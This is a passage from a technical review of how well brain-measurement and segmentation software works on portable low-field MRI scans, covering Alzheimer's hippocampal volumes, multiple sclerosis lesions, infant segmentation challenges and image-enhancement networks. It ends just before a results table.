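For one patient at a single visit, natural variation between people is a bigger problem than typical measurement error. Suppose healthy people's hippocampal volumes have a standard deviation of 10%, as in the earlier invented norms. Someone who started 10% above average and has lost 20% now has a volume only 12% below average, which is within the normal range. A 3 T scan has the same limitation. Portable scans add random error and perhaps a bias like the one in St. Louis, so a clinic would need norms from portable scans. It could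 then treat a very low volume as a reason for further tests.

Follow-up is harder because yearly changes are much smaller. The review gives a hippocampal volume loss of 4.66% a year in Alzheimer's disease and 1.41% in healthy people. *Lower hippocampal volumes at baseline are associated with higher volume loss* found a similar 1.57% in healthy older people. Hsu and colleagues' rescans of healthy adults on the Swoop imply that two measurements of the same person's hippocampal volume can differ by up to 8.4% without any real change. The 2024 study's rescans of seven patients, which typically differed by less than 4%, are consistent with that.

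| Time needed for one person's change to exceed rescan error | Swoop | 3 T |
|---|---|---|
| To detect any loss in Alzheimer's disease | 1.8 years | 5 months |
| To distinguish that loss from healthy ageing | 2.6 years | 8 months |

These times, which assume steady shrinkage and no change of scanner software, make portable scans poorly suited to checking a patient's hippocampus every year. The scans could still track the average change in a large group. In 100 patients, rescan error would add only about 0.4 percentage points of uncertainty to that average. Data for testing this in patients are scarce. The longitudinal dataset in *On the accuracy of image registration in portable low-field 3D brain MRI*, from a memory clinic at Yale, contains eight people.

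Anti-amyloid drugs can cause swelling in the brain, which appeared on the 3 T scans of four of the 23 treated patients in Shimony and colleagues' study. On the portable scans, WMH-SynthSeg marked only part of each affected area, and total white matter lesion volume didn't distinguish these four from the other treated patients. These results don't support using the software to monitor treatment safety. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Can Portable Low-Field MRI Facilitate Viable Triage and Health Equity*, Tammie Benzinger, a co-author of the study, proposes a more limited role for portable MRI. A portable scan near the patient's home would help select candidates for treatment, who would then have a 3 T scan.

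### No tested Alzheimer's classifier

Researchers have trained many networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease on high-field scans, but no one appears to have published a test of such a network on real 64 mT scans. The nearest experiment, by Olchanyi, Sorby-Adams and colleagues (2026) in *Enhanced Portable Ultra Low-Field Diffusion Tensor Imaging with Bayesian Artifact Correction*, used simulated scans. They took high-field diffusion scans of 39 people with Alzheimer's disease or late MCI and 138 controls, reduced the scans to a portable scanner's resolution, added noise, and enhanced them with a network called DiffSR.

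A simple linear classifier, fitted separately to each version of the scans, had an AUC of 0.54 on the originals, 0.55 on the degraded scans and 0.59 after enhancement. All three are close to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether a good classifier would still work on 64 mT scans.

Enhancement also had mixed effects on measurements of the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres connected to the hippocampus. In the original scans, water moved more freely in the patients' fornix than in the controls', and its movement had a weaker preferred direction. The degraded scans still showed the freer movement but not the weaker directional preference. After enhancement, the difference in directional preference was significant again, but the difference in how freely water moved no longer was.

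## Multiple sclerosis: lesion segmentation with and without retraining

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres and leaves lesions that look bright on FLAIR scans. Neurologists use the number, size and location of these lesions to diagnose the disease and choose treatment. Researchers have run lesion-segmentation models built for high-field scans directly on portable scans of people with MS. Nobody appears to have done the same with an Alzheimer's classifier. One group has compared such segmentation models with networks it trained on portable scans.

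### A 3 T program on portable scans

In an early test, Arnold, Tu and colleagues scanned 36 adults with known or suspected MS on a Swoop and at 3 T on the same day (*Sensitivity of portable low-field magnetic resonance imaging for multiple sclerosis lesions*, 2022). At least one of two physicians saw lesions on the portable scans of 31 of the 33 patients analysed. The smallest detectable lesion in each patient averaged 5.7 mm across on the portable scan and 2.1 mm at 3 T.

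The group then ran MIMoSA, a segmentation program developed for 3 T scans, on both sets of images without retraining it. For each voxel, MIMoSA estimates the probability of a lesion from the brightness on several kinds of scan and from how those brightnesses vary together. Its portable and 3 T segmentations shared at least one lesion in 30 of the 33 patients. Lesion volumes correlated at r = 0.89 and had similar averages, 13.5 ml on the portable scans and 11.9 ml at 3 T, but the mean Dice score was only 0.23.

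Lesion volumes from the portable and 3 T scans had a correlation of 0.89, but errors in individual patients could still be large. The published averages, standard deviations and correlation imply that the portable volume was typically about 7 ml plus 0.55 times the 3 T volume. By that formula, MIMoSA would report about 7 ml for a patient with no lesions and about 23 ml for a patient with 30 ml of lesions. Arnold and colleagues saw the same pattern in their plots, where MIMoSA marked too much in mild cases and too little in severe ones.

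Many of the false lesions were veins. Blood in the large vein along the top of the brain looks bright on the Swoop's FLAIR scans but not at 3 T, so a program developed on 3 T scans would rarely have had to distinguish it from a lesion. MIMoSA also marked the pineal gland and bright artefacts near the brain's surface. Even among marked areas larger than 1 ml, 36% didn't overlap any lesion in the 3 T segmentation. MIMoSA also produced that segmentation, so some of the disagreement may reflect errors at 3 T.

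LST, another program for high-field scans, did worse. Laso and colleagues ran it on portable FLAIR scans of 12 people with MS and compared the lesion volumes with LST's own volumes from high-field scans. The correlation was −0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. WMH-SynthSeg, which was trained on artificial scans of random contrast and resolution, reached 0.85 on the same portable scans.

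### Four methods on the same 84 people

In *Portable Ultra-Low Field MRI Deep-Learning Algorithms for White Matter Lesion Segmentation*, Thommana, Donnay and colleagues (2026) tested how much training on portable scans helps. They used same-day Swoop and 3 T scans of 104 adults, 98 of whom had MS, with 20 people for training and 84 for testing.

To make the reference segmentations, two raters outlined the lesions they could see on each portable FLAIR scan and checked them against the 3 T scan. They left out bright spots that looked normal at 3 T and didn't add lesions that only the 3 T scan showed.

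The group ran MIMoSA and WMH-SynthSeg without retraining them. It trained the other two methods, nnU-Net and PLAn, on the 20 portable scans and their outlines.

nnU-Net is a widely used system for training segmentation networks. One half of the network shrinks the image step by step to capture context, the other half restores the resolution, and direct connections between them carry fine detail across. nnU-Net chooses its own settings from properties of the training scans, such as image size and voxel spacing, so researchers can apply it to a new kind of scan with little manual tuning.

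*Pseudo-Label Assisted nnU-Net enables automatic segmentation of 7T MRI* (Donnay, Dieckhaus and colleagues, 2023) describes PLAn, a method that adds a training stage. The team developed it for 7 T scans and had only five with corrected outlines for training. They first trained nnU-Net on 3 T scans that another program had labelled automatically, then continued training it on the five 7 T scans, a step called fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, adjustments to the network started at a hundredth of their usual size, so it kept much of what it had learned at 3 T. In eight new patients, the lesion Dice score was 0.86, compared with 0.72 for nnU-Net trained on the 7 T scans alone.

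For the portable version, Thommana and colleagues downsampled the 3 T scans of the 20 training patients to 1.7 × 1.7 × 5 mm voxels. They trained the network on these scans first, then fine-tuned it on the same patients' portable scans.

The table shows results for the FLAIR-only versions of nnU-Net and PLAn. Dice scores are means, and the other figures are medians or rank correlations.

| Method | Trained on portable scans | Dice | False lesions per scan | Reference lesions found | Lesion volume (ml) | Volume correlation |
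|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMoSA | No | 0.24 | 82 | 71% | 18.9 | 0.41 |
| WMH-SynthSeg | No | 0.30 | 10 | 67% | 7.7 | 0.70 |
| nnU-Net | Yes | 0.41 | 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| PLAn | Yes, after 3 T | 0.50 | 1 | 60% | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Reference | – | – | – | – | 4.2 | – |

Training on just 20 portable scans almost eliminated false lesions. Training first on 3 T scans improved the result further, even though these came from the same 20 people. Thommana and colleagues didn't test whether 3 T scans from more patients would help, which would be easy to do because 3 T scans are plentiful.

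Adding T1-weighted scans didn't significantly improve either nnU-Net or PLAn. A clinic that only wants lesion volume could therefore skip that scan and save about six minutes.

MIMoSA's volume correlation was much lower here than in 2022. This may be partly because Arnold and colleagues used the ordinary correlation coefficient, which a few patients with very large lesion volumes can dominate, while Thommana and colleagues used a rank correlation, which limits their influence. The patients and the scanner software also differed.

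The comparison somewhat favoured nnU-Net and PLAn, because they were trained on outlines by the same two raters who drew the test reference, at the same hospital. They could therefore learn where those raters tend to draw a lesion's edge. This advantage could explain some of the difference in Dice scores, but not MIMoSA's 82 false lesions per scan. One of the raters also graded the segmentations without knowing which method had produced them, and gave PLAn the best marks. A test at a second hospital would show how much of the improvement holds elsewhere.

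PLAn's Dice score of 0.50 is well below the 0.86 it reached at 7 T, although the two scores come from different patients.

### False lesions and missed lesions

MIMoSA marked more than four times the reference volume but covered less than half of the reference lesion voxels. Only 12% of the voxels it marked belonged to a reference lesion. Thommana and colleagues tried other probability thresholds, with little effect on the overlap. A stricter threshold probably removes real lesions along with the bright veins.

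Bergsland, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-low-field MRI for bedside imaging of severe multiple sclerosis*, ran WMH-SynthSeg on portable FLAIR scans of four groups. As the reference, they used another program's outlines, which one reader had corrected by hand. WMH-SynthSeg mostly marked too much tissue around the ventricles, and occasionally labelled dark areas on FLAIR as lesions. Its median volume of 7.7 ml did not differ significantly from the reference, but this is weak evidence that the volumes are right.

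| Group | Hand-corrected volume (ml) | WMH-SynthSeg volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| People with MS, mean age 32 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Older people with less severe progressive MS | 23.8 | 17.3 |
| Older people with severe progressive MS | 27.5 | 18.8 |

WMH-SynthSeg measured nearly 6 ml of lesions in healthy people, so a reading of 6 ml could come from a healthy person. In the most severe group, it underestimated lesion volume by about a third. Across the four groups, its estimate rose by only about half a millilitre for each additional millilitre in the hand-corrected volume. If the same relationship holds within one patient over time, the software would report only about half of any growth in lesions. Either error could be present despite the high correlations for lesion volume in the memory-clinic studies.

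The hand-corrected lesion volumes from the portable scans agreed well with those from 3 T (absolute-agreement ICC 0.92). The program that drew the initial outlines had not been trained on images from either scanner. Manual correction is therefore another way to fix a transferred model's errors, though it takes an expert's time for every scan.

nnU-Net had the opposite problem. It marked almost nothing falsely but missed half of the reference lesions, and it drew many of the others too small. With only 20 training scans, it may have seen too few faint lesions to distinguish them from noise. PLAn first saw the same patients' lesions on clearer 3 T scans, including many that the portable outlines left out, which may be why it found more of them.

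The group also compared lesion volumes with scores on the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS), which runs from 0 (no disability) to 10 (death from MS). Larger volumes were associated with worse scores for the human reference and every method except MIMoSA, both before and after adjustment for age. For each additional millilitre of lesion volume, the EDSS score was higher by 0.07 points with the human reference, 0.10 with PLAn, 0.13 with nnU-Net and 0.17 with WMH-SynthSeg.

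The steeper slopes don't mean that WMH-SynthSeg measures disease better, because software that reports only half of the true difference in volume between patients would also double the slope. A method whose volumes are associated with disability ranks patients roughly in the right order, which may be enough for a trial comparing large groups, but it can still mark the wrong tissue. WMH-SynthSeg's volumes were associated with disability even though 78% of the voxels it marked lay outside the reference lesions.

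### Lesions that the portable scan doesn't show

Some lesions leave no usable signal in the portable scan. To estimate how many, Thommana and colleagues examined 126 separate lesions on the 3 T scans of five patients. The raters outlined 51 of them (40%) on the portable scans. They outlined about 78% of the lesions larger than 50 microlitres (4.6 mm across if round) and 7% of the smaller ones.

The proportion of lesions included in the portable outlines also varied by location. The outlines included 40 of the 64 lesions beside the ventricles, but only 8 of 41 in the deep white matter, 3 of 16 next to the cortex, and none of the five in the corpus callosum, cerebellum and brainstem. These proportions are rough because there were only five patients. The researchers had also deliberately excluded people with large merged lesions.

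These gaps matter for diagnosis, which depends partly on finding lesions in more than one part of the nervous system. The usual diagnostic criteria count lesions at least 3 mm across. A round lesion of that size has a volume of 14 microlitres, well within the size range where the raters found only 7% of lesions. A portable scan with no visible lesions therefore can't rule out MS. Arnold and colleagues cite 2021 consensus guidelines that recommend against using scanners below 1.5 T for the disease.

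Neurologists also look for new lesions to judge whether a treatment is working. None of these studies tested the detection of new lesions on portable scans. HMP Global Learning Network's report on a May 2026 conference presentation lists it as a subject for future research.

Longer scanning can make some of these lesions visible. A 60-microlitre lesion in one of Arnold and colleagues' patients did not show on a single six-minute portable scan, but it appeared when they averaged three scans, moving the patient's head slightly between them. With eight scans, which took 48 minutes, its contrast with nearby white matter reached 72% of the 3 T value.

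Some false lesions also come from the scan itself, since people who see only the portable scan make similar mistakes. The Hospitalist reported on a Hyperfine-funded study in which two readers assessed portable scans without seeing the high-field ones. Both made few false calls beside the ventricles but more near the cortex and in deeper tissue. The review *Ultra-low-field MRI* notes that trained radiologists do well if they read such scans conservatively, so nnU-Net's caution is not necessarily a fault. But a clinic that would send everyone with a suspected lesion for a 3 T scan may prefer a few false alarms to missed lesions.

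### Which reference to use

Thommana and colleagues also made a reference from the 3 T scans by correcting a program's outlines by hand. The median Dice score between this reference and the portable one was only 0.32. A model that reproduced the portable outlines perfectly would therefore have a median score of 0.32 against the 3 T outlines.

Missed lesions explain only part of this. Thick slices blur the edges of lesions, and the two scanners distort the head differently. If two identical outlines of a spherical lesion 5 mm across are offset by 2 mm, their Dice score is 0.43. For this reason, neither Bergsland and colleagues nor Laso and colleagues calculated Dice scores between the two scanners.

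Total volumes agreed much better, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Volumes from the portable scans were typically 0.8 ml larger, even though the raters had missed many lesions. The missed lesions were mostly small, and the large voxels made the outlines of the detected lesions too big, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

The portable reference is the fairer test of a model because it includes only lesions that a person could find on the same scan. MIMoSA still did badly, with a mean Dice score of 0.24 against the portable reference, compared with 0.23 against 3 T segmentations in 2022. Lesions that the portable scan failed to show therefore can't explain MIMoSA's low score.

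The 3 T reference is more informative for a patient than the portable reference. PLAn found a median of 60% of the lesions in the portable reference. If that reference contains 40% of the lesions visible at 3 T, PLAn finds roughly a quarter of the lesions visible at 3 T. This estimate is crude because the 40% comes from five patients, but a clinic that saw only the 60% figure would expect too much, so studies should report detection rates against both references.

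Outlines from the portable scan are safer for training than outlines from the 3 T scan. If developers pair portable scans with 3 T outlines, they penalise the network for omitting lesions that the portable scan doesn't show. The network can then improve its score by marking places where MS lesions are common, such as the edges of the ventricles. Such marks would be invented detail, even where they were correct. PLAn largely avoids this because its final training stage uses the portable outlines.

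Even reference outlines drawn on high-field scans vary with the method used. *FLAIR-only joint volumetric analysis of brain lesions and atrophy* compared two manual methods in 66 people who had had a first episode suggestive of MS. The two methods gave median lesion volumes of 2.3 and 5.5 ml at 3 T, and 0.6 and 3.8 ml at 1.5 T.

### Brain shrinkage measured at the bedside

People with severe MS often can't travel to a hospital scanner, so researchers know little about their brains. Bergsland and colleagues took a Swoop to a residential home in Massachusetts and scanned 24 people with severe MS, using a lift to move them onto the scanner table. Two had necks or shoulders too stiff for their heads to fit properly in the coil. The researchers compared the other 22 with 16 people of similar age who had less severe progressive MS.

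Lesion volumes did not differ significantly between the groups and were not associated with disability. This differs from Thommana and colleagues' result, but their patients were much less disabled, with a median EDSS score of 2 compared with 8 in the residential home. In late disease, brain shrinkage seems more informative than lesion volume.

The measured shrinkage depended on the software. SIENAX, an older program that sorts tissue mainly by brightness, measured the cortex as 15% smaller in the severe group. WMH-SynthSeg measured it as 6% smaller, a difference that was not significant after adjustment for age, sex and head size. Cortical volume correlated with EDSS scores at −0.60 when measured with SIENAX and at −0.07 with WMH-SynthSeg. WMH-SynthSeg also failed to segment the thalamus in five of the 22 people with severe MS.

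Bergsland and colleagues think that WMH-SynthSeg pulled the volumes towards the average. A strong prior would have that effect, and badly shrunken brains may differ from most brains in the network's training data.

Alternatively, SIENAX may have exaggerated the difference. In a shrunken brain, the fluid-filled folds are wider, and a 5 mm slice mixes more fluid with the thin cortex. A program that relies on brightness may then label some of the cortex as fluid.

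The group's other cohort, 33 younger people with MS and 14 healthy people, somewhat supports this second explanation. Everyone had both a portable and a 3 T scan. SIENAX measured the cortex as 8.4% smaller in people with MS on the portable scans, but only 4.9% at 3 T. WMH-SynthSeg gave 8.5% on the portable scans, close to the 7.1% from FreeSurfer at 3 T, so it did not shrink the difference in this cohort. The comparison of severe and less severe MS used only portable scans, so it can't show whether the true difference is closer to 6% or 15%.

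## Infant brains: a segmentation challenge on portable scans

An infant's brain differs from an adult's in size, shape and tissue contrast, and most segmentation models were trained on adult scans. A portable scan of an infant therefore differs from their training data in both the population and how the image was acquired. Researchers have tested how well models segment these scans in a yearly competition called LISA, and some of the errors they found were in the reference labels.

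### Tissue contrast that reverses in the first year

On an adult's T2-weighted scan, white matter looks darker than grey matter, largely because it contains myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. Newborns have little myelin and more water, so their white matter looks brighter than their grey matter. Baljer, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Ultra‐Low‐Field Paediatric MRI in Low‐ and Middle‐Income Countries* that as myelin forms, the two tissues overlap so much in brightness at about six months that the border between them is hard to find. The adult pattern appears at about one year. A weak field reduces the contrast between the tissues at any age.

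Infants' small brains also make segmentation harder. The voxels in these studies' infant scans measured about 1.5 × 1.5 × 5 mm, much like those in adult scans, but an infant's hippocampus is smaller, so a larger share of its voxels also contain neighbouring tissue. Infants also move a lot, and Martin, Kurmi and Sappo (2026) point out in *LoFi RADIO* that the receiving coil is often one built for adult heads.

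SynthSeg struggles with the youngest infants, although domain randomisation should help because the random training contrasts include reversed ones. Baljer, Briski and colleagues (2025), in *GAMBAS*, excluded ten children aged three months or younger from a comparison because SynthSeg's results for them were "highly inconsistent". In the 2024 study, Dice scores were lower at three months than at six, but image-quality scores didn't show the same drop, which suggests that the problem lies in the segmentation software rather than the images. SynthSeg learned its shapes from adults, and its generator gives all white matter the same average brightness, whereas myelin forms in some parts of an infant's white matter before others.

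### The LISA challenge

LISA stands for Low field pediatric brain magnetic resonance Image Segmentation and quality Assurance. Teams train models on the same portable scans, and the organisers score the models on scans whose labels they keep hidden. The first edition, in 2024, covered image quality and the hippocampus and drew 35 submissions from 10 countries, according to IISc's *Dr. Vaanathi Sundaresan and team topped the LISA 2024 challenge* (2024). The 2025 edition added the basal ganglia, deep grey matter structures that help control movement. The 2026 edition covers 11 structures, including the thalami and the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the brain's two halves.

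The scans come from Swoop scanners in Cape Town, Kampala and Karachi. In 2025 the segmentation task had 79 training cases and 12 validation cases, all from healthy infants aged about 1 to 16 months. Each case is a single T2-weighted image that combines scans in three planes.

Every training case has two sets of labels. Annotators drew one set on the portable image and the other on the child's 1.5 or 3 T scan, where borders are clearer. They then used registration (computer alignment of two images) to transfer the high-field labels to the portable image. The organisers score entries against the high-field labels.

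In *Asymmetric Paired-Annotation Learning for Multi-Structure ULF Pediatric Brain MRI Segmentation*, Pham, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of labels in the 2026 training data. The median Dice score between them was 0.86, and the lowest was 0.66. On the 2026 validation leaderboard in August, many of the leading entries scored between 0.82 and 0.83. These figures come from different children, but they suggest that the best models disagree with the official labels only slightly more than the other set of labels does. Small differences between leading entries are therefore weak evidence of which model outlines anatomy better.

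The quality task asks models to grade seven kinds of artefact, such as noise, motion and distortion, as absent, moderate or severe. An automatic grade could help an operator with little training spot a poor scan and repeat it before the infant goes home. The top three of 16 teams scored 0.8356, 0.8334 and 0.8322 on the 2026 validation data. Martin and colleagues came third. When they repeated the training with different random starting points, their score on the training data varied by about 0.006, which is more than the 0.0034 gap between first and third place.

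The quality score also gives more weight to common grades, and most scans have no artefact, so a model can score well while missing many of the rare severe artefacts. In tests on the training data, Martin and colleagues scored 0.97 for banding but only 0.74 for distortion, which matters more for measuring volumes.

### Pretraining on high-field scans of infants

In *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields*, Zalevskyi, Bulut and colleagues (2025) used high-field data to make up for the small number of portable scans. Their team came first for the hippocampus and third for the basal ganglia in the 2025 challenge, according to the Medical Image Analysis Laboratory's code page.

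The group used two public collections of 3 T scans. dHCP has 887 scans from around the time of birth, labelled by software. BOBs has 71 scans of infants aged one to nine months, with labels that experts corrected by hand. The group generated artificial scans from these labels, with random contrast, slices 1 to 5 mm thick, and simulated motion and other k-space errors. It then trained some networks on the real 3 T scans as well.

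Before any training on LISA scans, the networks trained on BOBs did much better than those trained on dHCP, even though dHCP has twelve times as many scans. This seems to be because the infants in BOBs are closer in age to those in LISA, although BOBs's better labels may also have contributed.

The group also tested whether a network does better if it learns to label the whole brain rather than just the structures in the challenge. Whole-brain labels improved the best results for the hippocampus but worsened those for the basal ganglia.

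Next, the group trained the networks on LISA's portable scans, using either all the training cases or only those with well-aligned labels. It then combined several networks by majority vote. The table tracks the best single network for each task by the challenge's combined error score, where lower is better.

| Training | Hippocampus | Basal ganglia |
|---|---|---|
| High-field labels only | 1.240 | 1.088 |
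| Then all LISA training cases | 0.199 | 0.129 |
| Then only well-aligned LISA cases | 0.118 | 0.236 |
| Majority vote of several networks | 0.075 | 0.032 |

Training on portable scans gave by far the largest improvement, as it did for MS lesions. The paper has no result for a network trained on LISA alone, so it doesn't show how much the pretraining added. The majority vote raised the Dice score from 0.69 to 0.71 for the hippocampus and from 0.86 to 0.87 for the basal ganglia. These final scores are probably slightly too high, because the group tried various combinations on the same 12 validation infants.

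Removing the badly aligned cases improved results in three of six comparisons and worsened them in the other three, although Zalevskyi and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent. They also credit the basal ganglia score of 0.129 to the selected cases, but their table lists it under all cases. Removing cases left the networks with 29% fewer examples, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. The validation labels may also be misaligned, in which case a network that follows the anatomy more closely wouldn't always score better.

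### When the label is wrong

Zalevskyi and colleagues found the misaligned labels by accident. Some of their pretrained networks, which had not been trained on LISA labels, produced outlines that followed the ventricles visible in the portable image, while the official labels for the same infants were shifted to one side. In two such cases, the Dice scores for the affected structures were only 0.53 and 0.57, which would normally count as model failures. The group then inspected all 79 training cases and found misaligned labels in at least 23.

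Such errors are likely because LISA transferred the labels with linear registration, which can shift, rotate and stretch the whole image but can't bend one part of it. If the portable scanner distorts the image on one side of the head, the labels there won't line up with the anatomy, even if the rest do.

Misplaced labels lower Dice scores most for small structures, as with MS lesions. If the label for a structure 6 mm thick is 2 mm too far to one side, even a perfect segmentation gets a Dice score of only 0.67.

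Wrong labels can also make a poor model look good. If the labels in the training and test sets are off in the same direction, a network can learn the offset and score well for reproducing it. Zalevskyi and colleagues found that networks trained on misaligned labels reproduced the misalignment.

They also report that networks trained on labels drawn on the portable images did better than networks trained on the high-field labels, even when scored against the high-field labels. This is plausible if the alignment errors differ in direction from infant to infant. A network can't predict such errors from the image, so it learns more from labels without them. In 2026, however, Pham and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding the portable labels. Their network scored 0.795 with both sets and 0.798 with the high-field set alone. This wasn't a direct test of the same idea, because they capped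 the influence of the portable labels at 42% at any voxel.

Better registration wouldn't remove all label errors. In *miniMORPH*, Casella, Leknes and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experts outline structures on high-field scans of the same infants. The experts' volumes differed by 3 to 8% for the ventricles but by 27 to 48% for the corpus callosum. A low score for the corpus callosum may therefore reflect disagreement about where it ends. Developers would do well to look at their worst cases on the image itself before changing the model.

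### UNITY and its enhancement models

Much of this work comes from the UNITY Consortium, a research network that uses Swoops to study children's brain development in low- and middle-income countries. The Gates Foundation funds the consortium, according to the LISA organisers' *Low field pediatric brain magnetic resonance Image Segmentation and quality Assurance (LISA)*. Casella and colleagues report that less than 3% of available brain-imaging data comes from these countries. Some UNITY sites also have access to a conventional scanner, so researchers can scan the same child on both machines and train enhancement networks on the paired scans.

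Baljer and colleagues (2024) introduced the multi-orientation U-Net, which combines three thick-slice T2-weighted scans taken in different planes into one image with 1 mm voxels. The network was trained to match the child's 3 T scan in brightness and in the visual features detected by a second network, which had been trained on photographs. The training and test data came from 56 South African infants, 16 aged three months and 40 aged six months.

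GAMBAS, from 2025, needs only one scan. It combines a conventional image network with Mamba, a type of network that reads the image as a long sequence of points, following a winding path that keeps neighbouring points close together. A second network learns to distinguish the output from real 3 T scans, which pushes GAMBAS towards realistic images. The data were 215 pairs of scans from studies in Africa and Pakistan, and the children's mean age was 11 months.

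Both studies ran SynthSeg on the enhanced images and the 3 T scans. The table gives the average Dice score for four tissue classes.

| Image segmented | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Original portable scan | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Three planes combined, no neural network | 0.71 | – |
| SynthSR (2024) or LF-SynthSR (2025) | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| SFNet, an earlier network for children's scans | – | 0.69 |
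| Multi-orientation U-Net, one scan | 0.72 | – |
| Multi-orientation U-Net, three scans | 0.73 | – |
| GAMBAS | – | 0.79 |

The two columns aren't comparable because the children differed in age. In the 2024 study, the U-Net did only slightly better than combining three planes without a neural network. Its main advantage is that it did almost as well with a single scan, which helps when an infant won't lie still for three. Of the 82 infants in that study, 19 didn't complete all the scans and seven more had scans with major artefacts.

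The U-Net helped more with the volumes of some deep structures. For the caudate, the correlation with 3 T volumes was 0.94, compared with 0.84 for existing methods, and the average error fell from 0.36 to 0.05 ml. Across eight deep structures, though, the average CCC was only 0.73, compared with 0.66 for the combined planes.

GAMBAS raised the PSNR from 26.8 to 30.5 decibels and SSIM from 0.896 to 0.916. It outperformed SynthSR partly because it was trained on data from children in the same studies as the test scans, while SynthSR was trained on data from adults.

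Enhanced images are an unreliable measure of how much myelin a child has. The difference in brightness between grey and white matter was slightly larger in the U-Net's images (0.0297) than in the real 3 T scans (0.0285), so at least some of that contrast must come from the training data. The enhanced image of an infant whose myelin forms late could therefore look normal for the infant's age. Neither study tested this, and the South African infants had no known neurological abnormalities.

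### Which growth measurements hold up

Casella and colleagues built miniMORPH to measure brain volumes without enhancing the scans first. It combines scans from the three planes, aligns the result with a template for the nearest age (3, 6, 12, 18 or 24 months), and uses the template's map of where each tissue is likely to be to guide the segmentation. They used it on scans of infants from Cape Town and Kampala and compared 193 portable scans with high-field scans of the same children.

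Average growth curves looked realistic. Nearly every structure grew with age, and most grew more slowly over time. Children also ranked similarly by volume on both machines. In *Feasibility and Validity of Ultra‐Low‐Field MRI*, which used miniMORPH on 78 of the South African children, correlations ranged from 0.87 for the corpus callosum to 0.97 for the putamen. The wide range of ages raises these correlations, so they overstate how well the scans rank children of the same age.

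Absolute volumes are less reliable. miniMORPH's ventricle volumes were 27 to 47% larger than those from the experts' outlines, a far bigger difference than the experts had with each other. As in adults, voxels that mix fluid and tissue can be mistaken for fluid. A clinic that compared these volumes with high-field norms would wrongly identify enlarged ventricles in many healthy infants.

A bias that changes with age also distorts measurements of growth. Compared with the experts' outlines, miniMORPH overestimated the volume of the caudate at three months and underestimated it later. Suppose a caudate grows from 2 to 3 ml, and the software overestimates the first volume by 10% and underestimates the second by 10%. The measured growth would be about 23%, when the true growth is 50%. The real pattern of bias is uncertain, because the comparison had only five children at each age and the experts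 themselves disagreed about the caudate.

Errors were also most variable at three months, so measurements of a single young infant need particular caution. Casella and colleagues didn't repeat portable scans of the same infant within a few days, so their study can't show how much one child's brain must grow before the change exceeds measurement error.

Comparisons between sites are even harder. At 12 months, correlations with high-field volumes were between 0.76 and 0.94 in Cape Town, but several in Kampala were between 0.37 and 0.59. The portable scans may not be the cause of this difference, because Cape Town's reference scans were T2-weighted at 3 T, Kampala's were T1-weighted at 1.5 T, and all the templates came from Cape Town infants.

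One of Casella and colleagues' main findings is that infants with low birthweight had a smaller cerebellum and caudate, even after adjustment for head size. But all the low-birthweight infants were from Kampala and the comparison group was from Cape Town, so birthweight, other differences between the populations and differences in how well miniMORPH works at each site could all contribute. Scanning infants of both low and normal birthweight at each site would help to separate these effects.

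## Models that turn portable scans into high-field-like images

GAMBAS and the multi-orientation U-Net are examples of high-field synthesis, in which a network takes a portable scan and outputs an image that looks like a 3 T scan of the same head. Grover, Phair and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Ultra-low-field MRI with Segmentation-guided Adversarial Learning*, expect synthetic images to be easier to interpret because radiologists already know what 3 T images look like. Existing software is also designed for high-field scans. Islam, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving portable low-field MRI image quality through image-to-image translation*, write that the Swoop's noise and coarse resolution rule out traditional analysis tools, and they see translation as a way around this. Indrakanti, Trautmann and Simpson (2025), in *HULFSynth*, add that patients with one hospital scan could have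 cheaper portable follow-ups, and that enhancing these would make them easier to align with the original.

None of these reasons requires the network to add information about the patient, which it can't do. A person looking at the image can't tell which parts came from the scan.

### The ULF-EnC challenge

Researchers at Monash University in Melbourne organised a 2025 competition to compare such models. Its design document, *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Field MRI with Paired High-Field MRI Comparisons* (2025), presents enhancement as a way to extend diagnosis to places without high-field scanners. Each team received T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR scans of 50 people, taken on both a Swoop and a 3 T Siemens scanner and aligned with each other. The rules allowed no other training data. The organisers scored the enhanced images against 3 T scans they kept hidden.

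In its announcement of the test results, ULF-EnC (2025) gave the final score, calculated over the brain only, as

0.7 × SSIM + 0.1 × PSNR/32 + 0.1 × (1 − MAE) + 0.1 × (1 − NMSE),

where MAE is the mean absolute error in brightness and NMSE is a normalised squared error. The published rules had not mentioned dividing PSNR by 32. Without that division, one extra decibel of PSNR was worth as much as a 0.14 rise in SSIM. With it, one decibel was worth only 0.0045. Several teams replied that they had tuned their networks for PSNR, and one participant calculated that the original formula would have produced a different winner and moved the seventh-placed team up to third. Islam (2025), for the organisers, answered that the weights had never changed. The final formula does fit the stated 70% weight for SSIM better, but the teams had built their models for the other one.

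*Augment to Augment* (Zimmermann, 2025) describes the entry that came fourth of 26 submissions from 18 teams, with a final score of 0.779. Its network gained most from varied training images. On two people held out of training, SSIM rose from 0.68 without augmentation to 0.82 with random warping, contrast changes, blur, noise and two extra tasks on the 3 T scans. Zimmermann noticed that many of the portable and 3 T training scans were poorly aligned. Poor alignment also affects the scoring, because a sharp edge 1 mm from its position in the reference can score worse than a blurred one.

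### An entry that combined two networks

Grover and colleagues, at the University of Sydney, reasoned that a good enhancement has to preserve anatomy, so their pipeline starts with a segmentation:

1. A network called Swin UNETR labels each voxel of the portable scans as grey matter, white matter, fluid, skull, scalp or background. The group trained it on labels that standard software had drawn on the 3 T scans.
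2. Two separate networks each receive the portable scans and these label probabilities, and each produces a set of 3 T-like images. One is a three-dimensional CycleGAN. The other, T-REX, combines an image network with a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to each other.
3. The pipeline outputs a weighted average of the two results.

The group trained CycleGAN partly on the challenge score and gave that score more weight as training went on. T-REX was trained to match the 3 T scans in brightness, PSNR and edges, and to produce images that another network could not distinguish from real ones.

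The table gives results on the validation scans, with Zimmermann's entry for comparison. "Masked" scores leave out the background. The final-formula scores are recalculated from the published figures.

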